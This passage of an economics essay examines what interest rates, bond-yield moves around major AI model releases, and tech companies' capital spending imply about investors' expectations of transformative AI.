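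A simple calculation shows how much room even this evidence leaves. Suppose that after AI transforms the world, an extra dollar is worthless, because people are either dead or so rich that they don't need it. If there is a probability p that this happens before a bond matures in h years, the bond loses a share p of its value, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p)/h.

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield, percentage points | Rise in 30-year yield, percentage points |
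|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

If the 30-year real interest rate would be 2 percent without AI, a rate of 2.75 percent implies that investors see a 20 percent chance of transformation within 30 years. If it would be zero without AI, the same rate implies a 56 percent chance. Interest rates are therefore good evidence against near-certainty but poor evidence against a substantial chance, especially if transformation is most likely to come late in the 30 years.

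The link between growth and interest rates is also uncertain. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues find that countries with faster expected or actual growth have higher medium-term real rates, but earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings many new products, an extra dollar could stay valuable to people who are already rich, giving them a reason to keep saving.

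### How bond yields move when new AI models come out

Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of these problems by looking at changes in yields instead of their level. They study US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If releases made investors expect faster growth, Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen.

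Yields fell instead. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, declines this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. For windows of 30 days, the figure was 13 percent.

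Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters then expected general AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast date forward. Over the shorter windows, a fall that large would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news, because forecasters' estimated chance of human-level AI by 2040 still rose slightly around them.

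The pattern is interesting but not conclusive. The longer windows cover 61 trading days each, and their combined length is more than twice that of the whole period, so it is hard to separate the effects of successive releases. Dropping two or three dates can make the results statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. Around releases, Nvidia's stock price and the S&P 500 moved much as they did around random dates.

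### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or consider an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Both are hard to believe, and the second would require investors to have put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more in 2022.

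The model also can't distinguish good extreme outcomes from bad ones. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "bliss" and "doom" and show that both affect bond prices in the same way, because money is useless after either.

Other explanations allow growth expectations to rise while yields fall. In Caballero's, AI makes people with high saving rates richer. In a 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), investors who own shares gain from AI, but the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may not, and they save more because they expect to consume less. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In Maresca's earlier model, households save to win a share of AI labor, and this different assumption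 about who gains makes interest rates rise substantially.

Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest a third possibility in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*: if AI raises growth, the US government can repay its debt more easily, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield. Wachter and Wachter estimate that 2 extra percentage points of growth a year would leave US debt at about 65 percent of GDP after 30 years instead of 120 percent, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates.

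The price of insurance against a US government default is some evidence against this last explanation. It should have fallen if the bonds had become safer, but Andrews and Farboodi point out that it hardly moved around most releases. However, they used five-year insurance, and its price is weak evidence about the government's finances in 2050.

Yields may also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025), finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Developers keep less of the profit from open models, so the pattern would fit explanations in which yields fall because AI enriches a small group of shareholders. However, the sample is small, and open models differ from closed ones in other ways.

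### Why investors might spend much less than GATE's planner

The companies spend about one-thirtieth of what GATE recommends, but this doesn't mean investors think GATE's technology is only one-thirtieth as likely or as valuable.

One reason is that chips wear out. If a quarter of them do so each year, only 6 percent are left after ten years. A company certain of full automation in 2036 would therefore have little reason to buy chips for it now. In Wachter and Wachter's basic model, investment depends only on what companies expect for the following year. GATE's planner spends early largely because research done today brings automation closer, but a company would have to share that benefit with everyone else.

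Investors also require a higher return. Bringing full automation forward from year 10 to year 9 is worth $30 trillion at an interest rate of 5 percent but only $11 trillion at the 15 percent that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI companies. A high required return is reasonable for a risky investment whose profits rise and fall with the rest of the stock market.

These reasons combine with doubt about the technology. The five companies' expected extra earnings would be $620 billion a year if AI had a one-in-eight chance of adding $50 trillion to world output within the life of today's chips and they kept a tenth of it. The figure would be the same if AI were certain to add $1.2 trillion and they kept half. The spending is the same in both cases, although the first is close to how GATE models the technology and the second is close to Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario.

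Long-term commitments are somewhat better evidence than chip purchases of what companies expect in the distant future. Microsoft's commitments for leases that hadn't yet started, mainly for data centers, rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Alphabet has signed leases for up to 25 years and a $9.9 billion contract for electricity from 2027 to 2047. These companies clearly expect to need a lot of computing in the 2030s, but they could use it for ordinary cloud services, so the contracts aren't proof that they expect AI to replace most human work.

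Spending after 2027 should help show whether supply shortages or low expectations for AI are limiting investment. If companies already have all the AI capital they want by then, the moderate scenario implies that their investment will fall from $1,090 billion to about $440 billion a year. If they expect a 50% chance of another boom, the model without delays gives $1,715 billion for 2028. Spending near the higher figure would mean that companies expect much more from AI than the 2.7-fold rise, unless they are mainly racing each other.
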